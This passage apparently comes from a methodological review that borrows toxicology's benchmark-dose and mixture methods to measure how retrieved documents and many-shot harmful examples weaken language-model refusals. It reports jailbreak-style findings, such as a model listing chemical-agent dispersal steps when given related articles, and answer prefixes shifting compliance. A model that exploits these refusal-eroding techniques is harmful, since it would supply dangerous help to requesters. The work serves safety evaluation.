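| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Each comparison tests a different explanation, but in every case something else changes too:

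| Comparison | Explanation it tests | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Article with the answer against no documents | New knowledge | The instruction and the length |
| Related articles against random ones | The topic of the text | The length |
| Random articles against no documents | The mere presence of text | The instruction |

New knowledge has by far the largest effect. All five models gave the harmful information much more often when an article contained it. They also answered 82–92% of harmless questions correctly when a document contained the answer, so poor reading can't explain the lower rates elsewhere in the table.

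Related articles also led to more correct harmful answers than random ones in every model, although neither kind contained the answer. Compared with no documents, related articles made little difference for Phi (44 questions against 36) and Qwen (60 against 55), and lowered the rate of correct harmful answers in the other three models.

The safety judges rated clearly more of Qwen's responses as harmful with related articles than with none. Qwen gave the reference answer hardly any more often, so it was apparently providing harmful material of its own. For example, when asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen refused if it had no documents. With related articles, it noted that they lacked the details, then listed steps anyway. With random articles, it noted that they were unrelated and gave no steps.

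Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude from the random articles that long context alone does not make models unsafe, but the test is too weak to support this conclusion. The prompt told the model to use its own knowledge in the no-document condition, but only the documents in the other three. A model that follows this instruction cannot answer from random articles, even if it would otherwise comply with the request. The random articles may also have been short. In the one example the researchers print in full, they total about 8,000 characters, compared with 34,000 for the related articles.

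### Why a safe document might weaken refusal

The simplest explanation is that the model reuses harmless facts from the documents in unsafe answers. An and colleagues saw this in a sample of answers, including one in which a model turned a document on countering climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In other answers, the unsafe material came from the model's own knowledge, even though the prompt told it to use only the documents.

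Results from Zephyr-Beta suggest that safe documents raise Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers more by weakening refusal than by adding knowledge. Zephyr-Beta is a Mistral model fine-tuned without the usual safety alignment, so it has fewer refusals to lose. Safe documents left its rate of unsafe answers almost unchanged (36.7%, compared with 38.5% without documents), while unsafe ones doubled it. If safe documents mostly worked by supplying useful facts, we would expect them to raise Zephyr-Beta's rate too. However, this is only one model, and the rate of unsafe answers doesn't measure how useful those answers were.

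Another possibility is that the instruction to answer from documents competes with the training to refuse. Yu and colleagues suggest that such prompts may lead a model to act as a summariser of sources, or may outweigh its safety instructions. As a remedy, they told agents to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before searching, then to check their answers. The results give this explanation some support, because the new instructions made a large difference in some cases, but they were not a dependable fix. In the Llama-3.2-3B agent that searched Wikipedia, they raised refusals on one set of unsafe prompts from 86% to 97%, close to the plain model's 98%. On a harder set, they recovered only ten of the 17 percentage points lost, and in GPT-4o-mini's Wikipedia agent, refusals on the first set fell from 85% to 76%.

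Training is a stronger remedy. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeSearch*, a separate project from the agent test of the same name, that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the models they were built on. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmless questions and harmful requests cut a 7-billion-parameter agent's harmful answers by more than 90%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. This fits An and colleagues' suspicion that ordinary safety training doesn't carry over to retrieval, but doesn't prove it, because Zhan and colleagues also rewarded safe search queries, which would have changed the documents the agent saw.

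They also found that agents gave more harmful answers when they searched than when they didn't. Searching may not be the cause, because an agent that is going to refuse a request has no reason to search. The requests that lead to a search may be the ones it would have answered anyway.

The remaining explanation is length. Gehrmann, a Bloomberg researcher, suggested in VentureBeat's *Does RAG make LLMs less safe?* that developers had not fully considered very long inputs in safety training. This may be true, but it doesn't easily explain why the effect can appear with a single paragraph.

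The best evidence for an effect of length comes from longer documents. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 requests about documents averaging 5,424 words. Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to 74.2% of the requests without the document and 13.4% with it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 89.9% and 77.7%. Relevant documents and longer documents both made the models less safe.

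Part of the gap comes from the scoring. With the document, Lu and colleagues ran each request twice, placing it once before the document and once after, and counted the model as safe only if both answers were safe. Without the document, the model had to give only one safe answer. If a model's two answers were independent and the document had no effect, this scoring would lower Haiku's score from 89.9% to 81%, which accounts for most of its decline. Llama-3.1-8B's score would fall only to 55%, so scoring alone does not explain its larger decline. But the documents were not screened to be harmless. Workers found them by searching for terms related to safety problems, then wrote requests designed to draw out unsafe answers.

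### Safe for which request?

Whether a document is benign depends on the request, so a safety label on the document alone is not enough. A bus timetable is normally harmless, for example, but it could help someone who has asked when a particular person will be waiting alone at a stop. The studies also used different tests. An and colleagues asked whether a document was unsafe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked whether it could directly and substantially answer the question, and excluded even partial answers from the related articles. Some paragraphs that pass the first test would fail the second, which may be one reason safe documents had a larger effect on the older Llama models than related articles had on Llama-3.1-8B.

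A tester could measure a document's usefulness directly by giving each harmful request to a model without refusal training, with and without the documents, and having a judge score how much real help each answer gives. If the documents don't improve the answers, they add no useful knowledge for that request, so any extra compliance they cause in a safety-trained model comes from weaker refusal. Yu and colleagues used suitable models, which other developers had altered to suppress refusals, but they compared the agents with these models instead of using them to score documents.

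### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the number of documents and their relevance separately while keeping document length the same. An experiment could do so with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 documents, each cut to 250 tokens. All the documents would be related to the request, and the experiment would compare sets in which none contains the answer with sets in which one does.

To keep length constant, the tester would fill every prompt up to 32 documents, or about 8,000 tokens, with random safe ones. The zero dose would then be 32 random documents. A second series would leave out the filler, so length rises with the number of documents, and would add random documents as a third type. If compliance rises with related documents in both series but not with random ones, the topic is responsible. If it rises with random documents too, length is at least part of the cause.

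The tester should draw the related documents from a pool of similar relevance and shuffle their positions. Otherwise the first document would always be the best match, and relevance would again fall as more documents were added.

Both series should run with two instructions, one restricting the model to the documents and one also allowing its own knowledge. An and colleagues found that the choice of instruction made little difference with retrieved documents, but with random documents the restriction may hide a loss of refusal. The design also includes the bare request with no special instruction, which brings the total to 59 conditions after removing duplicates. With 200 requests, each model needs 11,800 answers and about 50 million input tokens, roughly a tenth of the input that the earlier factorial design requires.

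## Calculating a benchmark dose and testing for a threshold

An experiment like this one gives a compliance rate at each dose. To turn the rates into a benchmark dose, a tester chooses the benchmark response, fits several curves, averages them, weighting each by how well the data support it, and reads the dose and its interval from the average. The tester has to choose the benchmark response first, because someone who has already seen the curve could pick a value that gives a convenient dose. More and colleagues also advise against raising it afterwards to make a wide interval look better.

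### Choosing the benchmark response

The usual 10% extra risk reflects what animal studies can detect. If none of 50 untreated rats has a tumour, five rats with tumours in a dosed group of 50 would be a statistically significant increase (one-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 0.03), but four would not (p = 0.06). A smaller benchmark response would often put the estimated dose below the range where the study could detect any effect. More and colleagues accept other values if the analyst justifies them.

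A tester can put thousands of requests to a language model, so the benchmark dose can be based on a smaller extra risk, though detecting it takes many more requests. With a background response of 2% and different requests at each dose, an 80% chance of detecting 10% extra risk takes about 100 requests per dose. For 1% extra risk, it takes about 4,000. Using the same requests at every dose reduces these numbers, and so does fitting one curve to all the doses.

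The choice should also depend on how much harm the extra answers could do. If a service with a 2% background rate receives a million harmful requests, 1% extra risk means 9,800 more answers and 10% means 98,000. For requests about weapons, 10% seems far too permissive. A sensible compromise is to use 1% as the main value and also report the 10% value, which smaller studies can estimate.

Much smaller values are impractical for most test sets. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test of 520 harmful requests that produces no harmful answers. This result is only about 1.3 times as likely if the true rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, so it is very weak evidence for the lower rate. By Kaur's formula, it would take about 4,600 requests without a harmful answer to favour the lower rate by ten to one.

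### Three curves through the same two points

An invented example shows how much the benchmark dose can depend on the curve. A model complies with 2% of harmful requests on their own and 51% after 64 harmful examples. The tester has measured nothing in between. If r is the benchmark response and P₀ the background, the curve has to reach:

P* = P₀ + r(1 − P₀)

With a background P₀ of 2%, the benchmark dose for 10% extra risk is the dose at which the fitted curve reaches 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98 = 11.8%. For 1% extra risk, the curve must reach 2.98%. Hardy and colleagues point out that P₀, the background on the fitted curve, may differ slightly from the observed background rate.

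The first candidate is a Hill curve with a ceiling of 1, a half-effect dose of 64 examples and a steepness of 2:

P = 0.02 + 0.98 × n² / (64² + n²)

Subtracting 0.02 and dividing by 0.98 gives the extra risk, so the equation to solve is:

r = n² / (64² + n²), which gives n = 64 × √(r / (1 − r))

The benchmark dose is 64 × √(1/9) = 21 examples for 10% extra risk and 64 × √(1/99) = 6.4 for 1%.

The other two curves are straight lines in log-odds. The log-odds are −3.892 at 2% and 0.040 at 51%, a rise of 3.932. Reaching 11.8% from 2% takes a rise of 1.880, and reaching 2.98% takes a rise of 0.409.

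If the log-odds rise in proportion to n, each example adds 3.932 / 64 = 0.0614. The benchmark doses are then 1.880 / 0.0614 = 31 examples and 0.409 / 0.0614 = 6.7 examples.

If the log-odds rise in proportion to log(n + 1), the slope is 3.932 / log 65 = 0.942. For 10% extra risk, log(n + 1) = 1.880 / 0.942 = 1.996, so n = e^1.996 − 1 = 6.4. For 1% extra risk, n = e^0.434 − 1 = 0.5.

| Curve | Benchmark dose, 10% extra risk | Benchmark dose, 1% extra risk | Compliance at 8 examples | At 16 | At 32 |
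|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 21 | 6.4 | 3.5% | 7.8% | 21.6% |
| Log-odds linear in n | 31 | 6.7 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 12.7% |
| Log-odds linear in log(n + 1) | 6.4 | 0.5 | 13.9% | 22.7% | 35.5% |

The benchmark doses differ by a factor of about five at 10% extra risk and twelve at 1%. The last result is less than one example, so a single example would already exceed the benchmark response. The first two curves nearly agree at 1%, but this is a coincidence of these numbers and no reason to trust the curves.

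The tester has to measure intermediate doses to tell the three curves apart, because all three pass through the same points at zero and 64 examples. With 200 requests at 16 examples, the Hill curve predicts about 16 compliant answers, the curve linear in n about 10, and the curve linear in log(n + 1) about 45. At 32 examples, the predictions are 43, 25 and 71.

### Averaging the curves

Even with intermediate doses, several curves may fit about equally well. Using only the best-fitting one would make the benchmark dose look more certain than it is. More and colleagues recommend Bayesian model averaging, in which every curve starts with the same weight and gains or loses weight according to how probable it makes the observed data.

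If the model complies with 14 of the 200 requests at 16 examples, the Hill curve gets a weight of 63% and the curve linear in n gets 37%. The curve linear in log(n + 1) gets about one part in 100 million. If the model then complies with 40 of 200 at 32 examples, the Hill curve's weight rises to 99%.

This calculation treats the three curves as completely fixed, which exaggerates how decisive the data are. In a real analysis, each curve has adjustable constants. The analyst gives every constant a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data. A curve's weight then depends on how probable it makes the data on average across the plausible values:

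weight of curve i = m_i / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k)

Here m_i is that average probability for curve i, and k is the number of curves.

For yes-or-no effects, the European guidance uses eight curves with three constants each. One is the Hill curve. In another, the log-odds rise in proportion to a power of the dose, which can be n or √n. None has log-odds linear in log(n + 1), the form Dai and Patel used, so a tester studying refusal should add that curve.

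*A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use the weights to get one interval. Each fitted curve gives a probability distribution for the benchmark dose. The method mixes these distributions in proportion to the curves' weights. The BMDL is the dose with 5% of the mixture below it, and the upper bound, or BMDU, is the dose with 95% below it. Given the data and the priors, the true benchmark dose has a 95% probability of being above the BMDL.

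In the rat study from the introduction, the best-supported curve had a weight of 40% and the Hill curve 17%. The individual curves gave BMDLs from about 1.5 to 2.7 mg. Bayesian averaging gave an interval of 2.1 to 8.3 mg, while an older method, which repeatedly generates artificial data and refits the curves, gave 1.7 to 5.9 mg.

Averaging can hide a serious disagreement between curves. If two equally weighted curves give benchmark doses of 6 and 31 examples, the average may fall at a dose that neither curve supports. Testers should publish each curve's result and weight along with the average, as the guidance's reporting template requires. They should also check that at least one curve fits the data well, because the weights only show how the curves compare with each other.

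### The interval and its ratio

Hardy and colleagues recommend always reporting the interval instead of the benchmark dose alone. The ratio of the BMDU to the BMDL shows how precise the estimate is.

For the invented example, a standard large-sample approximation shows how the interval depends on the number of requests. It assumes that the Hill curve is correct and that the tester uses different requests at each of five doses: 0, 8, 16, 32 and 64 examples.

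| Requests per dose | 90% interval, 10% extra risk | Ratio | 90% interval, 1% extra risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.7 to 31.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 to 14.7 | 5.2 |
| 200 | 17.7 to 25.7 | 1.5 | 4.3 to 9.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 to 23.2 | 1.2 | 5.3 to 7.7 | 1.4 |

With 200 requests per dose, the BMDL is about 18 examples for 10% extra risk and 4 for 1%. A 1% benchmark response needs about five times as many requests for the same ratio. These intervals don't account for uncertainty about the curve's shape, so fitting the wrong curve to 1,000 requests would give a narrow interval around a wrong estimate. The intervals would also be too narrow if the tester counted repeated answers to one request as independent. For similarly grouped data, such as rat pups from the same litter, More and colleagues use a model that allows for correlation within groups.

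The guidance advises caution about using the BMDL in any of these cases:

- No curve fits the data well.
- The BMDU is more than 50 times the BMDL.
- The benchmark dose is more than 20 times the BMDL.
- The benchmark dose is less than a tenth of the lowest non-zero dose tested.

More and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs have no theoretical basis and that nobody had tested them systematically. They seem too lenient for language models, since an interval from 1 to 45 examples would pass. Testers who can run more requests could aim for a ratio below three.

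### Defaults designed for animals

Priors matter most when the data are weak. Aerts and colleagues analysed a study of rat litters exposed to a flame retardant, with only eight litters at each dose. The number of litters with malformed or otherwise abnormal fetuses was 6, 5, 8 and 8 as the dose rose from zero. The Bayesian method gave a ratio of about 8, while the older method gave 29,523. The Bayesian result is more usable, but 32 litters with a 75% background rate provide little information about a small rise in risk, so the priors must account for much of that precision.

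Another of their examples resembles a common mistake in refusal tests, starting at a dose where the response is already near its maximum. They simulated a substance with a true benchmark dose of 0.019 and tested it at 0, 0.5, 5 and 50. In the data set they show in detail, the Bayesian interval was 0.014 to 0.336, which includes the true value, but the central estimate of 0.143 was more than seven times too high. The older method's estimate was 0.00001. A tester who tried 64, 128 and 256 examples on a model that stops refusing after ten would have the same problem, and better statistics would only partly solve it.

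In another simulation, the response rose very steeply from the smallest doses. The Bayesian BMDL should have been below the true benchmark dose in 95% of 1,000 simulated data sets, but it was in only 77%. In the other 23%, a limit based on the BMDL would have been too permissive. The older method did slightly worse, at 73%. Both simulations used continuous measurements, so the figures may differ for yes-or-no responses.

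A Hill curve with a steepness below 1 is infinitely steep at dose zero. Aerts and colleagues note that toxicologists often consider this biologically implausible, and their default prior gives such curves a probability of only 22%. That biological argument doesn't apply to language models, and refusal could well follow such a curve. An and colleagues found that a single retrieved document could change a model's behaviour significantly, and log-odds that are linear in log(n + 1) also rise fastest at the start. A tester should therefore repeat the analysis with a prior that gives steep curves more weight.

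A language model may keep refusing some requests after any number of examples, but the European curves all approach 100% at very high doses, and Aerts and colleagues regard a lower ceiling as biologically implausible. If the ceiling in the invented example were 60%, a Hill curve with the same steepness through the same two points would have a half-effect dose of 27 examples, and the benchmark dose for 10% extra risk would fall from 21 to 12 examples. The European defaults would then overestimate how much context is safe, unless measurements at intermediate and high doses revealed the lower ceiling.

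### Thresholds and detection limits

A threshold is a dose below which added context has no effect, so P(d) = P(0) for every smaller dose d. Finding no harmful answers up to some dose does not establish a threshold there, because there may be an effect below the detection limit, which is the smallest effect that a particular experiment can reliably find. This limit depends on the number of requests as well as on the model.

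After zero harmful answers to n independent requests, the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has an adverse event. The formula sets the upper limit at 5.8% for 50 requests and about 0.2% for 1,404. Drug safety specialists use a shortcut called the rule of three, described in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which sets the limit at 3/n, or 6% and 0.2% here. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use a two-sided version of the formula, which gives 7.1% for 50 requests. These limits apply only to requests like those in the test.

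If a model answers none of 50 harmful requests with no examples and none of 50 with 16 examples, the true rate could still have risen from almost zero to 5%, well above a benchmark response of 1%.

A true threshold is unlikely in any model that picks words at random according to their probabilities, as most chatbots do. Added text changes those probabilities, if only slightly, so it almost certainly changes the chance of a harmful answer too. The benchmark dose is more useful in practice because it is the dose at which the change becomes large enough to matter.

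Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much an ordinary test can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models without any added context. They first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing the most probable token, and then 10,000 random answers:

| Model | Requests with a harmful first answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
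|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Errors by the AI judge could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests. But Olmo-3-7B's figure is below 63%, so judge errors probably don't explain most of the result for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge handled the two models' refusals very differently.

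Nazeri and colleagues offer a way to show that the rate of harmful answers is above zero even when random sampling finds none. For a single prompt, their program searches for harmful continuations and adds up the probabilities the model assigns to them. The total is a lower bound on the true rate of harmful answers, as the judge defines them, because it counts only some of the possible ones. A search that finds none doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

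The log-probability of a harmful answer can rise while a test still finds no harmful answers. A graph of compliance would then look as if it had a threshold, flat at first and then rising, even if the log-probability had been rising since the first example. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) used log-probabilities to reproduce Anthropic's power law in Llama-3.1-8B, and the power law has no flat section at low doses.

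Log-probabilities describe only particular answers, but Angell and colleagues can estimate the overall rate. They steer a model towards complying, collect its answers, and weight each one by how much more or less probable it is in the original model. With 500 answers, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. A tester could repeat this at each dose to follow the curve far below the usual detection limit, but only with access to the model's internals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the chance of a bad answer to each test request to forecast failures among many more requests. Its discussion suggests monitoring the highest of these chances during use as a sign of how close a model is to failing.

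### When each request has its own threshold

A threshold for the average rate is unlikely, but individual requests can have sharp thresholds. If a model always chooses the most probable token, its response to a given input is in principle fixed, so it might refuse a request with 11 examples and answer it with 12.

Toxicologists have long used this idea for animals, each of which may tolerate a different dose. They call the spread of these limits a tolerance distribution. If T is the number of examples at which a model switches from refusing a request to complying with it, the share of requests that have switched by n examples is the share with T ≤ n. With many requests, this share rises smoothly, even though the switch for each request is abrupt. If the logarithms of the thresholds follow a bell curve, the result is the log-normal curve, one of the eight in the European guidance. A logistic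 distribution, which is similar but has slightly heavier tails, gives the Hill curve.

The Hill curve in the invented example could therefore have two different explanations. At 21 examples, the model complies with 11.8% of requests. It may have an 11.8% chance of answering any request each time someone asks, or it may always answer 11.8% of requests and never answer the rest. Both cases give the same benchmark dose, but repeated attempts are riskier in the first. A user who makes each request 20 times would get an answer to 92% of requests in the first case and 11.8% in the second.

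To tell these apart, a tester has to give the model each request several times at every dose, with the same examples each time. At 64 examples, where average compliance is 51%, two answers to the same request would agree half the time in the first case and always in the second. Real models probably fall in between. Angell and colleagues found that the chance of a harmful answer varies enormously between requests, which can't be seen from an average.

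*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a similar effect for repeated attempts. For each task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many tasks can follow a power law if some tasks are very hard. The average for Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law when the attempts were jailbreaks, so the shape of the average depends on how the chance of success per attempt is distributed across tasks.

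Individual requests may also switch back and forth. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) tested small language models for priming, in which earlier text makes a later word more likely. Average priming increased with the dose in all nine groups of models, but in the largest models with the most training, only 12 of 25 test items followed the trend consistently. A smooth average therefore doesn't guarantee that every request becomes steadily more likely to succeed.

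If thresholds vary between requests, the lowest one a tester finds depends on how many requests they try. With thresholds spread as in the Hill curve above, the lowest among 50 initially refused requests would typically be around nine examples, and the lowest among 1,404 would be around two. A "safe" dose based on the first observed failure would therefore fall as the test grew, while the benchmark dose estimate would stay about the same and become more precise.

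### When compliance falls and rises again

The eight standard curves can only rise, but refusal sometimes changes direction. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Gemini Flash declined almost no false-premise questions at up to 64,000 tokens, 35% at 256,000 and 25% at 512,000. The published rates suggest 240 questions at each length. If so, the fall from 35% to 25% is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02). The questions were harmless, so the result shows only that a model's tendency to decline can reverse.

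Kim and colleagues' three phases are a clearer problem for the benchmark dose, because more than one dose can fit its definition. In the test with medium-length harmful examples and a role-playing instruction, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 3% of requests at dose zero, so 10% extra risk means a compliance rate of 12.7%. Compliance rose past that level before two examples, fell below it between four and eight, and rose past it again between 128 and 512.

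A single benchmark dose would be misleading here. A rising curve fitted to all the data might put it at 50 examples, where the model was refusing nearly everything. Using only the last crossing would give a value above 128 examples, and a limit based on that would allow a dose of two examples, which produced 49% compliance. The tester should report the lowest crossing, every range of doses in which compliance exceeds the benchmark response, and the highest dose tested.

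A tester can estimate the lowest crossing by joining the measured rates with straight lines, or with a flexible curve that can fall as well as rise. The tester can then resample the requests thousands of times, find the lowest crossing each time, and take the 5th percentile of the results as the lower bound. This is a proposal for refusal studies and not part of the European method.

It needs many requests, because chance can produce a false crossing. If the true rate is 2% at every dose, a test of 50 requests will produce two or more compliant answers, enough to exceed 1% extra risk, about 26% of the time. Over eight doses, at least one false crossing would occur 91% of the time. The tester should therefore check any early crossing with new requests before reporting it.

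A fall in the response at high doses may have a separate cause. More and colleagues describe a study of lasiocarpine, a plant toxin, in which all the female rats on the highest dose had died by week 69. That group had fewer tumours than the groups on lower doses, presumably because the rats didn't live long enough to develop them. In such cases, an analyst following the guidance may leave out the highest dose if they document the reason.

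The equivalent for a language model is a context so long that the model can no longer find or carry out the request. *When Refusals Fail* questions how useful refusal rates are when nobody knows what triggered a refusal, which is a reason to find the cause before dropping any data. If the model can't restate the request at 200,000 tokens, or fails matching harmless tasks at that length, the tester can reasonably leave out contexts that long when fitting the curve, but the benchmark dose then doesn't apply to them.

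Leaving out a dose because compliance unexpectedly rises there would defeat the purpose of the test. If compliance never reaches the benchmark response, the result shows only that any benchmark dose is above the highest dose tested. Testing Llama-3.1-70B with 8 to 128 medium-length examples would have shown no crossing of the benchmark response.

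## Mixtures of harmless and harmful content

A benchmark dose describes one kind of text, but real contexts often mix several. A long conversation may contain dozens of ordinary questions and a few harmful ones that the model answered. Toxicologists have the same problem with pesticides, because people eat traces of several at once. They can't test every combination, so they predict a mixture's effect from the dose-response curves of its components.

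### Dose addition and independent action

More, Bampidis and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk*, recommend dose addition as the European Food Safety Authority's default. This method, also known as Loewe additivity, treats each substance as a diluted form of the others. Let d₁ and d₂ be the doses of two substances in a mixture, and let D₁ and D₂ be the doses that would cause a given response if each substance acted alone. According to the formula in *Review of Predicting Synergistic Drug Combinations*, the mixture causes that response when:

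d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂ = 1

Suppose 20 mg of substance A causes a 10% response, and so does 40 mg of substance B. Then 10 mg of A with 20 mg of B should also cause a 10% response, since 10/20 + 20/40 = 1.

The alternative is independent action, or Bliss independence, which treats the substances as separate causes of harm. An animal stays healthy only if it escapes the effects of both, so the unaffected shares multiply:

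R_mix = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)

If substance A alone affects 20% of animals and substance B alone affects 30%, then 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% escape both, and the mixture affects 44%. According to More and colleagues, this method is acceptable only if the substances probably act independently, no interaction is likely, and the response to each substance alone is known.

In a refusal test, the background response must count only once. If P₀ is the compliance rate with no added context, and P₁ and P₂ are the rates with each kind of text alone, independent action predicts:

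P_mix = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) / (1 − P₀)

The two methods can give different predictions even when a substance is mixed with itself. In the invented Hill curve from the previous section, 32 examples gave an extra risk of 20% and 64 gave 50%. Dose addition correctly predicts 50% for two batches of 32, while independent action predicts 1 − 0.80², or 36%. According to *Drug Combinations*, the two methods' results sometimes differ dramatically, which can depend on how strongly S-shaped the curves are.

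Synergy means that a mixture has a larger effect than the chosen model predicts, and antagonism means a smaller one. A tester who used independent action would find the 64 identical examples synergistic, which is absurd. Testers who claim synergy therefore have to name the model they used.

Synergy is fairly rare among chemicals. More and colleagues cite a review that found it in 7% of 194 pesticide pairs, 3% of 21 metal pairs and 26% of 136 pairs of antifouling agents, which keep organisms from growing on ships. The doses seldom differed from what dose addition predicted by more than a factor of ten. No such record exists for text, so testers have less reason to assume that either method works.

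### Three hypotheses about harmless examples

Dai and Patel tested mixtures of harmful and harmless examples on four open models. They took 1,404 harmful requests from three public test collections and gave the models up to 128 examples as earlier turns of the conversation, in which the assistant always answered the question. A version of GPT-OSS-20B altered to suppress refusals wrote all the example answers, and the classifier WildGuard judged whether the tested models refused.

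They compared three hypotheses. The total-count hypothesis is that compliance depends only on the total number of examples, because every example teaches the model to answer whatever it is asked. The harmful-count hypothesis is that only harmful examples affect compliance, because the model already answers harmless questions and learns nothing new from examples of doing so. The joint-count hypothesis is that both kinds affect compliance, but not equally.

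The first two are special cases of dose addition. If w is the potency of a harmless example relative to a harmful one, dose addition gives:

P = f(N_h + w N_b)

N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and f is the dose-response curve for harmful examples alone. The weight w is 1 under the total-count hypothesis and 0 under the harmful-count hypothesis. The broader joint-count hypothesis also allows harmless examples to reduce compliance.

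Dai and Patel tested the total-count hypothesis by fixing the total at values from 4 to 128 and varying the harmful share from zero to 100%. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, though under the hypothesis it should have stayed the same. The differences were statistically significant at every total.

The result for GPT-OSS-20B is less clear. Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish harmful from harmless examples. But they also tested harmless questions rewritten from the harmful ones, such as a request for bomb-making instructions changed to ask how to build a PC. With these, GPT-OSS-20B showed no significant difference at any total number of examples. It complied so rarely after either kind that there was little difference to detect.

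### How much harmless examples change compliance

Dai and Patel then fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless ones, and fitted the regression from the introduction:

logit P = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

If β₂ is zero, harmless examples have no effect, as the harmful-count hypothesis predicts. They reduce compliance if β₂ is negative, which Dai and Patel call dilution, and increase it if β₂ is positive, which is amplification. Adding n harmless examples to a prompt that has none multiplies the odds of compliance by (n + 1)^β₂. The odds column below gives this multiplier for 31 harmless examples.

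| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Odds multiplied by (0 to 31 harmless examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |

If Gemma complied with 60% of requests after some number of harmful examples, adding 31 harmless ones would lower that to about 43%. The effect in GPT-OSS-20B is statistically significant but small. OLMo's effect is not significant (p = 0.11). It may not be zero, but the p-value implies a 95% interval of about 0.91 to 1.01 for the change in odds, so any effect is probably small.

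In Llama, diluting harmful examples with harmless ones could more than offset their effect. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples. The examples still affected how it answered. When every example answer began with "Answer:", Llama copied this opening in at least 86% of its own answers, whatever the mixture.

Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples remind the model of its role as a helpful and harmless assistant. Length is another possible cause, because adding examples also makes the context longer and they did not run a control with neutral filler. Distance is a less likely cause, because the harmless examples came first in these tests, so adding more did not move the harmful ones further from the final request.

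### Testing the two methods on the same data

The regression multiplies the odds of compliance, so it differs from both independent action, which multiplies the probabilities of refusal, and dose addition, which combines the doses before applying the curve.

Suppose a model complies with 10% of requests without any examples, 40% after 15 harmful examples and 20% after 15 harmless ones. If the log-odds of compliance rise in proportion to log(N + 1), where N is the number of harmful examples, then 15 harmless examples have the same effect as about 2.5 harmful ones. Under dose addition, a mixture of 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples is therefore equivalent to about 17.5 harmful examples.

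| Method | Predicted compliance with both sets |
|---|---|
| Dose addition | 42% |
| Independent action | 47% |
| Dai and Patel's regression | 60% |

If the measured rate were 50%, the mixture would be synergistic by the first two methods and antagonistic by the third.

Dai and Patel already have the data to compare independent action with dose addition. Their contexts with only harmful or only harmless examples give a separate curve for each type. Under independent action, an analyst can predict compliance after a mixture of 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples using only the compliance rates after 32 harmful examples, after 32 harmless ones and after none, all of which Dai and Patel measured. To test dose addition, an analyst could fit the curve f to the harmful-only results, estimate the weight w from the harmless-only results, and predict the results for mixtures without further fitting.

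This works only if harmless examples raise compliance when used alone. If they lower it, no number of them will produce the required response, so D₂ does not exist and dose addition has no prediction to make. Independent action still gives a number, but it no longer describes two separate causes of compliance. One substitute is to assume that harmless examples prevent a fixed share of the compliant answers:

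P_mix = P_h × P_b / P₀

P_h is the compliance rate with harmful examples alone, and P_b is the rate with harmless examples alone. If harmless examples lower compliance from 20% to 15%, they prevent a quarter of compliant answers, so adding them to harmful examples that produce 60% compliance would lower the rate to 45%.

Small changes to the examples can affect compliance as much as the mixture does. When Dai and Patel began every example answer with "Sure I can help with that!", compliance rose by 9 to 16 percentage points in Llama and OLMo but fell by 19 to 23 in Gemma. Attackers can also combine examples with other techniques, and testers can't assume that the effects are additive.

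### The same mixture after each stage of training

OLMo's response to harmless examples changed during training. After supervised fine-tuning, Dai and Patel estimated β₂ at +0.092, so 31 harmless examples multiplied the odds of compliance by 1.38. After preference optimisation, β₂ was −0.011, and after the final stage, reinforcement learning, it was −0.012. The final stage lowered compliance overall but barely changed the effect of harmless examples.

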